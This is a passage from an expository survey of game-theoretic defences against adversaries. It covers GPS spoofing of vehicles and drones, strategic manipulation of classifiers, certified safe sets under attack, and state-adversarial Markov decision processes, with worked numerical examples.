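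Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed lies but increases false alarms. Numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues suggest that, for a given difference between the detection rate β and the false-alarm rate α, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal. The researchers also prove that sensitive detectors make senders more truthful. With such a detector, telling the truth often sets off a false alarm, and the sender hopes the receiver will then disbelieve the message. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, senders in the middle regime tell the truth 75% of the time if the detector catches 90% of lies and flags 30% of true messages, but only 25% of the time if it catches 70% and flags 10%.

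This last result does not carry over to GPS, because satellites always send the true signal. The spoofer can do no better than copy it, so the two types pool even when the vehicle uses its detector.

### Trusting only plausible readings

A vehicle can also check a message against its own prediction of its position. In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick, Chen and Zhu (2018) simulate two autonomous vehicles that should stay 8 units apart. The vehicles use a secure camera, a secure range finder, two compasses that are too expensive to attack, and two GPS readings that arrive through online services an attacker may have taken over. A GPS reading counts as *high-risk* if it differs from the prediction by more than 10 units, and as *low-risk* otherwise.

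The table gives the average cost over ten simulated runs. This cost increases with deviations from the intended course and with the steering needed to correct them.

| Attack | Vehicles' response | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors | Trust everything | 191,000 |
| Large errors | Reject high-risk readings | 43,000 |
| Small errors | Trust low-risk readings | 93,000 |
| Small errors, more frequent on one GPS reading | Trust low-risk readings | 923,000 |
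| Small errors, more frequent on one GPS reading | Never trust that reading | 133,000 |
| Small errors, more frequent on one GPS reading | Trust its low-risk readings at random | 137,000 |

When the vehicles trust every reading, large errors bring them within about 4 units of each other. Rejecting high-risk readings prevents this, but the attackers then make their errors small enough to pass as low-risk. The vehicles still trust low-risk readings because most of them come from uncompromised services. In equilibrium, both honest and compromised services send low-risk readings, and the vehicles trust these and would reject any high-risk one. The attackers still do damage, but on average about half as much as they would if the vehicles trusted every reading.

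The equilibrium depends on what fraction of the time the attacker controls each service. Pawlick and colleagues calculate this from a second game, FlipIt, in which an attacker and an administrator repeatedly take control of a service from each other, and each attempt reduces the player's payoff. For example, if the attacker moves a tenth as often as the administrator, it controls the service 5% of the time. In the simulation, the attacker initially controls the service behind one of the GPS readings 3% of the time. When cheaper malware raises this to 10%, the vehicles nearly collide if they keep trusting low-risk readings.

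The vehicles' best response is to ignore that GPS reading. But the attacker then has no reason to keep attacking, so the service becomes safe, the vehicles trust it again, and the attacks resume. The vehicles can break this cycle by randomly choosing whether to trust low-risk readings from the service, with a probability of trust that keeps the attacker's share of control at the highest level they can tolerate. The attacker cannot profitably exceed this level, however few resources its attacks require.

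The same reasoning applies to the earlier GPS example. If spoofers sent more than 32% of the messages, the vehicle would reject everything. Spoofers who need the vehicle to believe them would then have no reason to spend resources on sending false positions, but this would not deter those who would be satisfied if the vehicle stopped using GPS.

Pawlick and colleagues report that their method reduces the average cost of the more frequent attacks by a factor of at least six. Most of this reduction comes from three of the ten runs, in which the cost of trusting low-risk readings was between 1 and 4.2 million. The median cost falls only from about 245,000 to 138,000 when the vehicles decide at random whether to trust a reading. Rare disasters should matter to a designer, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often they happen.

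### Influence against detectability

In both the GPS example and the vehicle simulation, the attacker accepts a limit on its influence in order to avoid detection. Suppose a detector flags a position that is d metres off with probability d/100, and the vehicle rejects every flagged position. The average error that the attacker causes is then d(1 − d/100). A 90-metre shift usually triggers the detector and causes an average error of only 9 metres. The best choice is 50 metres, which gets through half the time and causes an average error of 25 metres. (Some attacks on learned policies avoid this trade-off because they are statistically undetectable.)

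*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces et al., 2026) studies the trade-off in a simulated fleet of driverless taxis. It uses real GPS data to estimate how easy spoofing is to detect, but does not compute an equilibrium. One dataset contains about 158,000 observations from an autonomous aircraft, both normal and under attacks of varying stealth. The other contains about 62,000 normal and 6,900 spoofed observations from ground vehicles. A statistical classifier turns features such as signal strength, Doppler shift and the number of visible satellites into a trust score between 0 and 1. Spoofed signals generally score lower than genuine ones, but the gap narrows as the attacks become stealthier.

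The simulation uses the streets of central San Francisco and bases demand on real taxi records. Every minute, a central dispatcher matches taxis to waiting passengers using the positions that the taxis report. Compromised taxis claim to be where a passenger is waiting, receive the job and never carry it out. They coordinate their targets and prefer passengers whom an honest taxi is about to reach. They keep their false positions within a maximum distance of their true ones to avoid detection. In most experiments, this limit is 10% or 50% of the longest trip in the network.

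One compromised taxi was enough to destabilise a fleet with 35 honest ones if it could shift its reported position far enough. Tighter limits on the shift did not prevent lasting damage, and they made the attackers' trust scores harder to distinguish from honest ones. "Destabilise" here means that the cost keeps growing, which can happen even if only a few passengers cancel each day, because the cost is the number of waiting passengers plus all cancellations so far. The fleet was also the smallest that could meet demand without an attack, so it had no spare taxis to make up for the lost trips.

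Francos and colleagues then add a monitor that removes suspected taxis from the fleet. One part removes a taxi if its average trust score over 67 minutes is too low. It uses an average because the cut-off is set so that a single score from an honest taxi falls below it a quarter of the time. The other part checks behaviour instead of positions, such as whether a taxi picks up its assigned passengers. The position-based trust scores expose some attackers early, and the behaviour checks eventually expose those whose false positions are close to their true ones. Using both parts gave the lowest costs and left the fewest attackers in the fleet.

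Averaging also helps in the GPS example. A spoofer whose messages trigger the detector 14% of the time makes the detector useless for judging a single message. Over 67 messages, however, this spoofer would trigger nine or ten flags on average, and a genuine source only three or four. This works only if the spoofer keeps transmitting and the false alarms are largely independent. Collecting that many messages also gives the spoofer an hour or so to do harm.

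The delay matters most for planners that look ahead. Francos and colleagues test a dispatcher that simulates the next 10 to 30 minutes before it assigns a job. While compromised taxis remain in the fleet, the simulations include trips that will never happen, and looking ahead can be worse than simple matching. Removing the attackers corrects the simulations but does not bring back passengers who have already cancelled. With a 10-minute horizon, the system could remain unstable even with the monitor. With a 30-minute horizon, 49 honest taxis and one attacker, looking ahead performed better than simple matching.

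These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, for two reasons. In the simulation, the trust scores depend on the distance between a taxi's reported position and its true one, but a real monitor would need an independent source for the true position. The simulated attackers also never serve a passenger assigned to them. An attacker that carried out some jobs properly could protect its behaviour score, a case Francos and colleagues leave to future work.

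### Unknown priors and several equilibria

All these calculations start from a prior, which the defender rarely knows. A rough estimate is often enough. In the GPS example, the same rule is best for any share of spoofed messages between 1% and 30%. But the true share can lie outside this range, and it varies from place to place. A prior that suits the Baltic would be far too high for most of the world. If only one message in a thousand is spoofed, 98% of the detector's flags are false alarms, and the vehicle should ignore them. Pilots who switch off their terrain alarms are reacting to the same problem. But a vehicle that ignores every flag accepts every spoofed message, which encourages more spoofing, and ignoring flags is the best rule only while spoofing is rare.

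Because past data may not show how often an attacker controls a service, Pawlick and colleagues derive this frequency from the FlipIt game. The defender then needs to know what attacks cost and what the attacker gains from them. These may be easier to estimate than the frequency of undetected attacks, but an error in them still leads to the wrong prior.

Even with the right prior, the model may not give a single prediction, because the signalling game in iSTRICT always has several equilibria. In one of them, every service sends high-risk readings and the vehicles trust them. Nobody sends low-risk readings, so the vehicles may hold any belief about them, including that they must come from an attacker. Pawlick and colleagues exclude this equilibrium with the *intuitive criterion*, under which the vehicles consider who would gain from an unexpected message. An attacker prefers trusted high-risk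 readings because they do more damage, while an honest service prefers low-risk ones. The vehicles should therefore conclude that an unexpected low-risk reading comes from an honest service, and trust it. Honest services would then switch to low-risk readings, so the original equilibrium would not hold.

The argument is plausible, but it requires the players to interpret unexpected messages the same way, and a real attacker may not. A designer can solve the problem more directly by fixing the vehicle's response to every message in advance, including messages nobody is expected to send. The attacker then knows the rule and does not have to guess what the vehicle will believe, as in Stackelberg models of GPS spoofing against drones.

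## Choosing the defence before the attacker moves

An attacker who buys a vehicle can test different inputs to see which ones work, while the manufacturer may need months to change the decision rule. A Stackelberg game fits this situation, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, study spam filters, whose opponents experiment in the same way. They warn against treating the two sides as if they moved at the same time and playing the Nash equilibrium. This is optimal for the defender only if the attacker also plays its equilibrium strategy, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter before it acts. Otherwise the defender may do arbitrarily badly. (Zero-sum games such as the checking game do not carry this risk.)

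### The two-level problem

Let L(d, a) be the defender's loss and G(d, a) the attacker's gain when the defence is d and the attack is a. For each defence, the attacker has a set of best responses:

A*(d) = the attacks a that maximise G(d, a).

The defender chooses the d that minimises L(d, a), given that a will come from A*(d). This is a *bilevel* problem, because the defender has to solve the attacker's problem to solve its own.

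If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the model also needs a rule for ties. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) describes the two usual conventions. Under the *optimistic* (or strong) convention, the attacker picks the best response that suits the defender most. Under the *pessimistic* (or weak) convention, it picks the one that hurts the defender most, so the defender minimises the maximum of L(d, a) over A*(d).

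The earlier illegal fishing example shows why ties matter and why commitment can help. In the equilibrium with AIS on, where the authorities act on about 56% of alarms, missed offences and false accusations together affect 5.3% of trips.

Suppose the authorities instead make a binding commitment to act on 57% of alarms. The expected penalty rises to 2.05, slightly more than the 2 that an illegal trip is worth, so the crews stop fishing illegally. The only remaining errors are false accusations, which affect 2.9% of trips, but the drawback is that every accused crew is innocent. Without a binding commitment, the deterrence would not last, because the authorities would soon stop acting on alarms that were always false. A rule built into a machine avoids this problem because the machine keeps applying it.

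If the authorities act on exactly five of every nine alarms, the crews are indifferent between obeying the law and fishing illegally. Under the optimistic convention they all obey, while under the pessimistic one they all fish illegally and the authorities miss half of the offences. The authorities can break this tie by acting on slightly more alarms, but a defender does not always have that option.

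When both sides have finitely many actions, a computer can find the best commitment with *linear programs*, problems with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. For each attack, one program finds the defender's best mix among those that make that attack the attacker's best response. The defender then chooses the mix with the best result. In the fishing example, the best mix that makes legal fishing the best response leads to errors on 2.8% of trips, compared with 50% for the best mix that makes illegal fishing the best response.

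If the defender can commit to choosing among its actions with set probabilities, and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, it also does no better. Committing to a single action can be much worse, as it was in the checking game.

### Inputs altered to pass a classifier

A *classifier* is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and genuine mail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success. Parents who know this rule can fill their attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

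In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then decides whether to alter its input, at a cost both players know. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. Contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus the cost of any change. Contestant therefore gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and alters its input only if the change needed costs less than that.

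Suppose the classifier scores each input between 0 and 1, and inputs with true scores of at least 0.5 deserve to pass. If raising the score costs 10 per point, Contestant will add up to 0.2. With the bar at 0.5, undeserving inputs with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5 also pass. If Jury raises the bar to 0.7, these inputs fail, and Contestant raises the scores of those between 0.5 and 0.7 so that they pass. The classification is now correct, but Contestant bears the cost of manipulating some inputs that already deserved to pass.

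This solution works only if everyone manipulates. If only attackers do, a bar of 0.7 also rejects honest inputs with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs come from attackers, and true scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Bar | Undeserving inputs accepted | Honest inputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 180 |

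Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If the score measures how safe a landing site looks to a drone, a wrong acceptance may mean a crash and a wrong rejection only a detour, so the threshold should be 0.7. For a spam filter, it should probably stay at 0.5, since losing a genuine message can do more harm than accepting an unwanted one.

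With evenly spread scores, a bar between 0.5 and 0.7 is never better than both ends. In general, the defender should keep raising the bar from t as long as

The loss from a wrong acceptance multiplied by the number of manipulators with true scores near t − 0.2 is greater than the loss from a wrong rejection multiplied by the number of honest inputs with scores near t.

If few honest inputs score between 0.5 and 0.65, raising the bar to 0.65 rejects few more of them. Limiting the manipulation itself also helps. If a better sensor reduces the attacker's reach from 0.2 to 0.1, a bar of 0.6 stops every undeserving input and rejects 90 honest ones instead of 180.

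Real classifiers use many features, so there are far more possible rules than positions for a bar. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem remains manageable if the cost of changing x into y is *separable*, meaning it equals c₂(y) − c₁(x), or zero if that is negative. The cost of books has this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra ones. An input x can then be accepted only if c₁(x) is greater than c₂(y) − 2, where y is the accepted input with the lowest c₂. The effect of any classifier Jury publishes therefore depends on this one number, which Jury can learn from examples. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard.

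Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when manipulation was slight and the cost function was noticeably wrong.

Hardt and colleagues do not consider keeping the rule secret a robust alternative, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models contestants who estimate an unpublished classifier from data such as other people's outcomes. Secrecy also makes the defender's task harder in one respect, because the defender has to predict what people will wrongly believe about the rule.

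### Training a classifier against the attacker's response

Brückner and Scheffer apply the same idea to *training*, in which a classifier learns its rule from examples. Their learner gives each feature a weight and scores an input by the weighted sum wᵀx, where w is the list of weights and x the list of features. The attacker then alters the inputs and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The learner chooses the weights that will do best on the altered inputs.

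Under their assumptions, the attacker has only one best response, which is to shift each input along w, the direction in which the score changes fastest. An equation can then replace the attacker's problem, and standard software can find a solution that no small change to the weights would improve, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) studies a version in which the attacker wants the score to be close to a target z without changing the input much. If the attacker minimises

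(wᵀx̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where x̂ is the altered input and γ measures how costly changes are, it closes a fraction ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + γ) of the gap between the original score and the target. With γ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 1, it closes half of the gap. If the learner halves every weight, the attacker closes only a fifth. Small weights therefore make a classifier harder to manipulate, but they also make it less sensitive to genuine differences. Finding the best balance is NP-hard in general, so researchers look for special cases that they can solve exactly.

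Assuming that the attacker has a single best response also avoids ties, but a real spammer may have many equally good ways to rewrite a message. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and trains the classifier against whichever of the attacker's best responses is worst for the classifier. In experiments on spam emails and fake reviews, this classifier predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's model.

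### Protecting drones from a GPS spoofer

Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, apply a Stackelberg game to navigation. The leader operates five drones that fly close together, each towards its own destination. The follower is a spoofer that wants to divert them to places where it can capture them. It can spoof only one drone at a time. It must also keep the false position within a fixed distance of the true one to avoid detection. This distance depends on the drone's fault detector and ranges from a few metres to about 90.

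A spoofed drone flies in the direction that would take it from its false position to its destination. Suppose the destination is 1,000 metres to the east and the spoofer makes the drone believe it is 50 metres further north than it is. The drone then steers slightly south of east. The spoofer chooses a false position that steers the drone towards the capture point, or as close to it as the limit allows, and updates that position as the drone moves.

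The defence is *cooperative localisation*. A drone can calculate its position on a map from its distances to three other drones whose positions it knows. Because one of them may be reporting a false position, the drone uses four neighbours and calculates its position separately from each group of three. If all four results agree but differ from its own GPS, the drone is under attack and uses the calculated position. If one of the neighbours is under attack, only the result from the group without that neighbour matches the drone's GPS.

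Eldosouky and colleagues also claim that n + 4 drones are enough when n are under attack. This fails when the attacker coordinates the false positions. If the attacker shifts the reported positions of four out of eight drones by the same distance in the same direction, each half of the fleet is consistent with itself, and the defender cannot tell from the distances between drones which half is right. As with other sensors, the defence needs more than half of the drones to be free from attack.

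Because the calculations and messages drain the batteries, the operator lets only one drone use the defence at each step. The spoofer sees which drone is using it and then chooses its target. The game is not zero-sum. Each player tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the drones and the destinations that player wants them to reach.

Over τ steps, each player has 5^τ sequences of choices, so a direct search would compare 5^(2τ) pairs of sequences. With 20 steps, that is about 9 × 10²⁷. Eldosouky and colleagues prove that solving each step separately gives a Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game, which reduces the work to 25 pairs of choices per step, or 500 over 20 steps. This shortcut fails in most sequential games, because the best move now may leave a player in a worse position later.

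The simulations compare the Stackelberg strategy with protecting a random drone at each step and with protecting the drones in a fixed order. The table shows how many of the five drones the spoofer can capture when the drones update their positions every 15 metres.

| Limit on the false position | Stackelberg | Random | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 m | 2 | 3 | 3 |
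| 90 m | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The advantage is modest, at most two drones. The number of captured drones also rises partly by definition, because a drone counts as captured once it is no farther from the spoofer's destination than the limit on the false position. How often the drones update their positions matters more. With a 60-metre limit, the Stackelberg strategy protects every drone if they update at least every 50 metres, but loses three if they update every 80 metres and four at longer intervals. An operator with spare battery power might therefore gain more from frequent updates than from choosing better which drone to protect.

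The operator must also know where the spoofer wants to take each drone. Eldosouky and colleagues suggest learning this through reconnaissance or from the diverted routes, but leave it to future work. In their game, the operator commits to protecting specific drones and the spoofer can see this choice, so the operator gives up the benefit of randomising.

If an attacker takes control of a drone, the other drones may still be able to contain it. Petruzziello and colleagues consider a hijacker who controls the drone's flight commands but cannot switch off its collision avoidance. The other drones move first, and the hijacker sees their positions before choosing a command. They can surround the hijacked drone so that its collision avoidance keeps it inside a chosen region. The researchers derive the exact conditions under which this works for one step, whatever command the hijacker gives within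 known limits.

### Certifying a safe region

The drone simulations show how a defence performs in particular cases, but some systems need a guarantee against every permitted attack. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus terms for an ordinary disturbance and an attack.

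The defender first chooses a *safe set*, a region of states in which it wants to keep the system. With two state variables, this is a polygon whose edges have fixed directions, and the defender decides how far out each edge lies. The attacker sees the polygon and then chooses which attacks will be possible, within a budget. It might become able to make large changes to one variable or smaller changes to both.

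The payoff is a *margin*, the largest number ε such that, from any state in the safe set, the controller can bring the next state at least ε inside every edge of the set, whatever the disturbance and permitted attack. If the margin is zero or positive, the controller can keep a system that starts in the safe set there forever. If it is negative, some combination of state, disturbance and attack will push the system out, and the size of the margin measures how far. The defender maximises the margin and the attacker minimises it. Because the game is zero-sum, all the attacker's best responses do equal harm, so it makes no difference which one the model assumes the attacker chooses.

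There are infinitely many safe sets and ways to spend the budget, but linear programs can solve the game exactly. Because the system is linear, a controller that can handle every combination of corners of the safe set, the disturbances and the attacks can handle everything in between. While the attack set keeps the same shape, a mixture of two budget allocations never produces a lower margin than the more damaging of the two, so the method only needs to check a finite number of extreme allocations for each shape. The corners of the safe set move linearly with its edges until an edge appears or disappears, so one linear program is enough for each shape of the safe set. Each program must find a single safe set that withstands all the extreme allocations, because the defender cannot change the set after the attacker has chosen.

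Athanasopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of a power grid, whose state consists of the deviations in frequency and mechanical power. Attacks on power use up the budget twice as fast as attacks on frequency, so the attacker has only three extreme options: do nothing, spend everything on frequency, or spend everything on power. The safe set can be a rectangle or a hexagon, so two linear programs solve the game.

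If the controller can observe the disturbance and the attack before it acts, the best hexagon has a margin of 0.64 (about 0.13 hertz in frequency) and the best rectangle has a margin of 0.48. If the controller has to act first, the best margin is only 0.16 for either shape. In this example, fast detection increases the margin much more than a better-shaped safe set does.

The guarantee holds only if the attack stays within the assumed budget and the controller knows the current state correctly. If an attacker could falsify readings of that state, the designer would also need a secure way to estimate it.

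### When the attacker's goal is uncertain

To predict the attacker's response, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that Stackelberg prediction games assume the defender has perfect knowledge of the attacker's costs and options. The defender could do without this knowledge by assuming that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, but Brückner and Scheffer consider that too pessimistic in many cases. A fraudster, for example, wants money and does not care about a spam filter's error rate.

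Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, calculate how much an operator loses through such pessimism. In their model, agents in a network choose between two conventions, x and y. Two linked agents each receive 1 + α if both choose x, 1 if both choose y and nothing if they differ. An agent that chooses y also has p deducted from its payoff. The operator decides which agents to link, and the attacker then attaches impostors, which always choose y, to agents of its choice. A connected group with m links and n agents switches to y once it has at least mα + np impostors, while an unconnected agent switches with just one.

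A *malicious* attacker wants to minimise the agents' total payoff. An *advertiser* wants as many agents as possible to choose y, like a company promoting a product. Suppose there are 20 agents and 10 links, with α = 0.8 and p = 0.7, so the total payoff without an attack is 36. The table shows how much of this payoff the agents lose to an attacker with 16 impostors.

| Network | Loss to an advertiser | Loss to a malicious attacker |
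|---|---|---|
| Ten separate pairs | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Five fully linked agents, 15 unconnected | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| A line of 11 agents, nine unconnected | 23.7 | 23.7 |

The fully linked cluster works well against the advertiser because the unconnected agents act as decoys. The advertiser can convert all 15 of them with one impostor each, whereas converting the cluster would take 12 impostors and gain only five agents. The malicious attacker targets the cluster anyway, because it produces most of the payoff. With only 15 impostors, neither attacker could convert the line, and the agents would lose just 6.3, so the line would be the best of the three networks against both.

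Collins and Brown find the same pattern in a larger example. With fewer than 117 impostors, the line is best against both an advertiser and a malicious attacker. Between 117 and 183, the operator should choose the cluster against an advertiser and separate pairs against a malicious attacker. Above 183, pairs are best against both. They also prove that, below the first threshold, the payoff lost by wrongly planning for a malicious attacker becomes a negligible share of the total as the network grows. Knowing the attacker's goal is therefore most valuable when the attacker is moderately strong.

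An operator who is unsure of the attacker's goal can weight each possible loss by its probability. In the small example, the cluster has a lower expected loss than the pairs if the probability of a malicious attacker is below about 38%. The operator may try to estimate this probability from past attacks, but an attacker who knows this can give false responses to mislead the operator.

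## An attacker who edits observations step after step

An autonomous vehicle's later decisions depend on its earlier ones. A false position reading may cause it to take a wrong turn, and it then has to continue from the wrong street even if every later reading is true. An attacker can exploit this by leaving the readings unchanged until the vehicle reaches the junction where a mistake will do the most harm, then falsifying them there.

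### Markov decision processes

The standard model for linked decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the system in state s chooses an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and its *value* V(s) is the expected total discounted reward when the system starts in s.

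The next state depends only on the current state and action, so a system that sees the current state does not need memory. It does not need to randomise either, and a single policy is best from every starting state. These three properties can fail when an attacker edits what the system sees.

### The state-adversarial model

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) add an attacker to the Markov decision process (MDP) and call the result a *state-adversarial MDP* (SA-MDP).

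1. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a report ŝ from an allowed set B(s).
2. The defender sees only ŝ and chooses an action with probabilities π(a | ŝ).
3. The system moves to its next state with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state and not on the report.

The set B(s), which limits the attacker, usually contains states close to s, such as the positions that a fault detector would accept. The model differs from a *partially observable* MDP, in which the sensor errs with fixed probabilities, because the attacker chooses the errors based on the defender's policy.

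Suppose the policy is fixed and memoryless, so that it depends only on the latest report. Zhang and colleagues show that its value under the worst possible attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a) + γV(s′)].

The square bracket contains the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the attack continues. The sum over s′ averages this over the states the action may lead to, and the sum over a averages over the defender's possible actions. The attack does harm because the action probabilities depend on the reported state ŝ, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. The minimum selects the most harmful report. Because the bracket includes V(s′), the attacker may accept little harm now to cause more later.

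A computer can solve this equation by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce it to at most a hundredth of its original size.

Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which the actions are reports and the rewards are the defender's losses. A best attack therefore always exists, and the attacker does not need to randomise. This lets a designer test the policy against the strongest permitted attack, at least when the number of states is manageable. Finding the best policy is much harder, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the original work gave no explicit algorithm for it.

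Zhang and colleagues do give a bound on the harm. The attacker can reduce a policy's value by at most α times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted false report can cause, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward.

This bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no false report changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.5%. It still suggests that a policy is harder to attack if it reacts little to small changes in the report, and some methods for training neural networks build on this idea.

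### A one-step example

Suppose three equally likely states, 1, 2 and 3, are arranged in a ring. The attacker can report each state as itself or as the next one, so B(1) = {1, 2}, B(2) = {2, 3} and B(3) = {3, 1}. The defender earns 1 if its action matches the true state and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, it always earns 1.

A report of 2 can come only from state 2 or state 1. The defender therefore has two sensible responses to any report. It can trust the report or choose the state before the reported one. The table shows what the defender earns.

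| | Attacker reports the true state | Attacker reports the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trusts the report | 1 | 0 |
| Defender chooses the state before | 0 | 1 |

If the defender trusts the report with probability x, it earns x against a truthful report and 1 − x against a false one. The defender maximizes the smaller of these payoffs by setting x = 0.5. If the attacker reports truthfully with probability y, the defender earns y by trusting the report and 1 − y by choosing the state before the reported one. The attacker minimizes the larger of these by setting y = 0.5. Each player therefore chooses between its two options with equal probability, and the value of the game is 0.5.

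The attack halves the defender's guaranteed payoff, but the reports are still useful, because a defender who ignored them would be right only a third of the time. If the attacker could report any state as any other, it could always report state 1, and the guaranteed payoff would fall to 1/3.

### Why no policy is best from every start

Zhang and colleagues use another three-state example, which we can picture as a robot in one of three rooms, X, Y and Z. At each step the robot either stays or moves from X to Y, from Y to Z or from Z to X. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving X and for staying in Y or Z. The attacker can report any room as any other, and γ is 0.99.

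Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave X and then stay put, which has a value of 100 from every room. The attacker reduces this value to 0 by reporting X as Y, so the robot stays in X, and reporting Y and Z as X, so the robot leaves them. The table gives the guaranteed value of several other policies.

| Policy | Start in X | Start in Y | Start in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
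| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Move on with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 10% | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Move on once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

All these policies ignore the reports. Always staying is the only memoryless policy that guarantees 100 from both Y and Z, but it earns nothing from X, where tossing a coin would earn 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no memoryless policy is best from every start, and they leave policies with memory to later work.

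Memory can raise the value from a particular start. The last policy in the table guarantees 100 from X, and the robot only has to remember whether it has moved yet. No memoryless policy guarantees more than about 61 from X, because the attacker can send the same report at every step. A memoryless robot then moves on with the same probability in every room, and the best such probability is about 10%.

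But memory does not guarantee a policy that is best from every starting state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves this with the same example. To earn anything from X when the reports are true, the robot must at some point move on after seeing only reports that it is in X. If the robot starts in Z, the attacker can produce the same reports. The robot will then leave Z at that point with some probability and lose a reward, so it cannot guarantee the 100 that a policy of always staying would guarantee from Z.

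The designer therefore has to specify the probability of each starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium when these probabilities are fixed and both players may use everything they remember. The defender's equilibrium policies are exactly those with the highest guaranteed value. If the robot is equally likely to start in any room, always staying guarantees an average of 67. If it starts in X 90% of the time and otherwise in Y or Z with equal probability, always staying guarantees only 10, while moving once and then staying guarantees 95.

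### How memory changes the lies

A *history-dependent* policy uses all past reports and actions. To see what this adds, suppose the state in the ring example moves forward one position at every step, whatever the defender does. The attacker again tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to report the true state or the next one.

A memoryless defender earns 0.5 per step against this attack. A defender with memory can compare each report with the position expected from earlier ones. As soon as the attacker switches between true and false reports, the new report differs from the expected position by one. False reports are always one position ahead, so the defender knows the true state from then on. Its expected reward is 0.5 at the first step, 0.75 at the second and 0.875 at the third, and approaches 1.

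An attacker with memory can prevent this by tossing the coin once and using the result to decide whether to lie at every step or never. The reports then fit two different starting positions, however long the defender watches, so the attacker again earns 0.5 per step. To keep up the deception, the attacker must remember its earlier reports and stay consistent with them.

In this example, memory helps the defender only if the attacker has no memory. In other games, memory helps one side more than the other, and it is hard to predict which.

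### Two half-steps

To calculate these equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, a kind of game that already has a solver. In this game, the attacker sees the true state and everything that happens, while the defender sees only its own actions and a series of observations.

An SA-MDP does not fit the one-sided game directly, because the players in that game move simultaneously, while the defender in an SA-MDP moves after seeing the report. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each step in two.

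1. In the first half-step, the attacker chooses a report from B(s), and the defender has only one possible move, which does nothing. The game passes to a placeholder copy of state s, and the defender receives the report.
2. In the second half-step, the defender chooses its real action, and the attacker has only a move that does nothing. The game passes to the next true state with the original probabilities.

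Two half-steps together have to discount the future as much as one original step, so each uses a discount factor of √γ. The reward comes in the second half-step, so it is divided by √γ to keep the total discounted reward the same. Every strategy in one game corresponds to exactly one strategy in the other, with the same payoff, so an equilibrium of the converted game is also an equilibrium of the SA-MDP.

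### Closing in on the value

Kaplowitz and colleagues adapt a 2023 solver by Karel Horák and colleagues. The solver uses *heuristic search value iteration* and works with the defender's possible beliefs about the true state.

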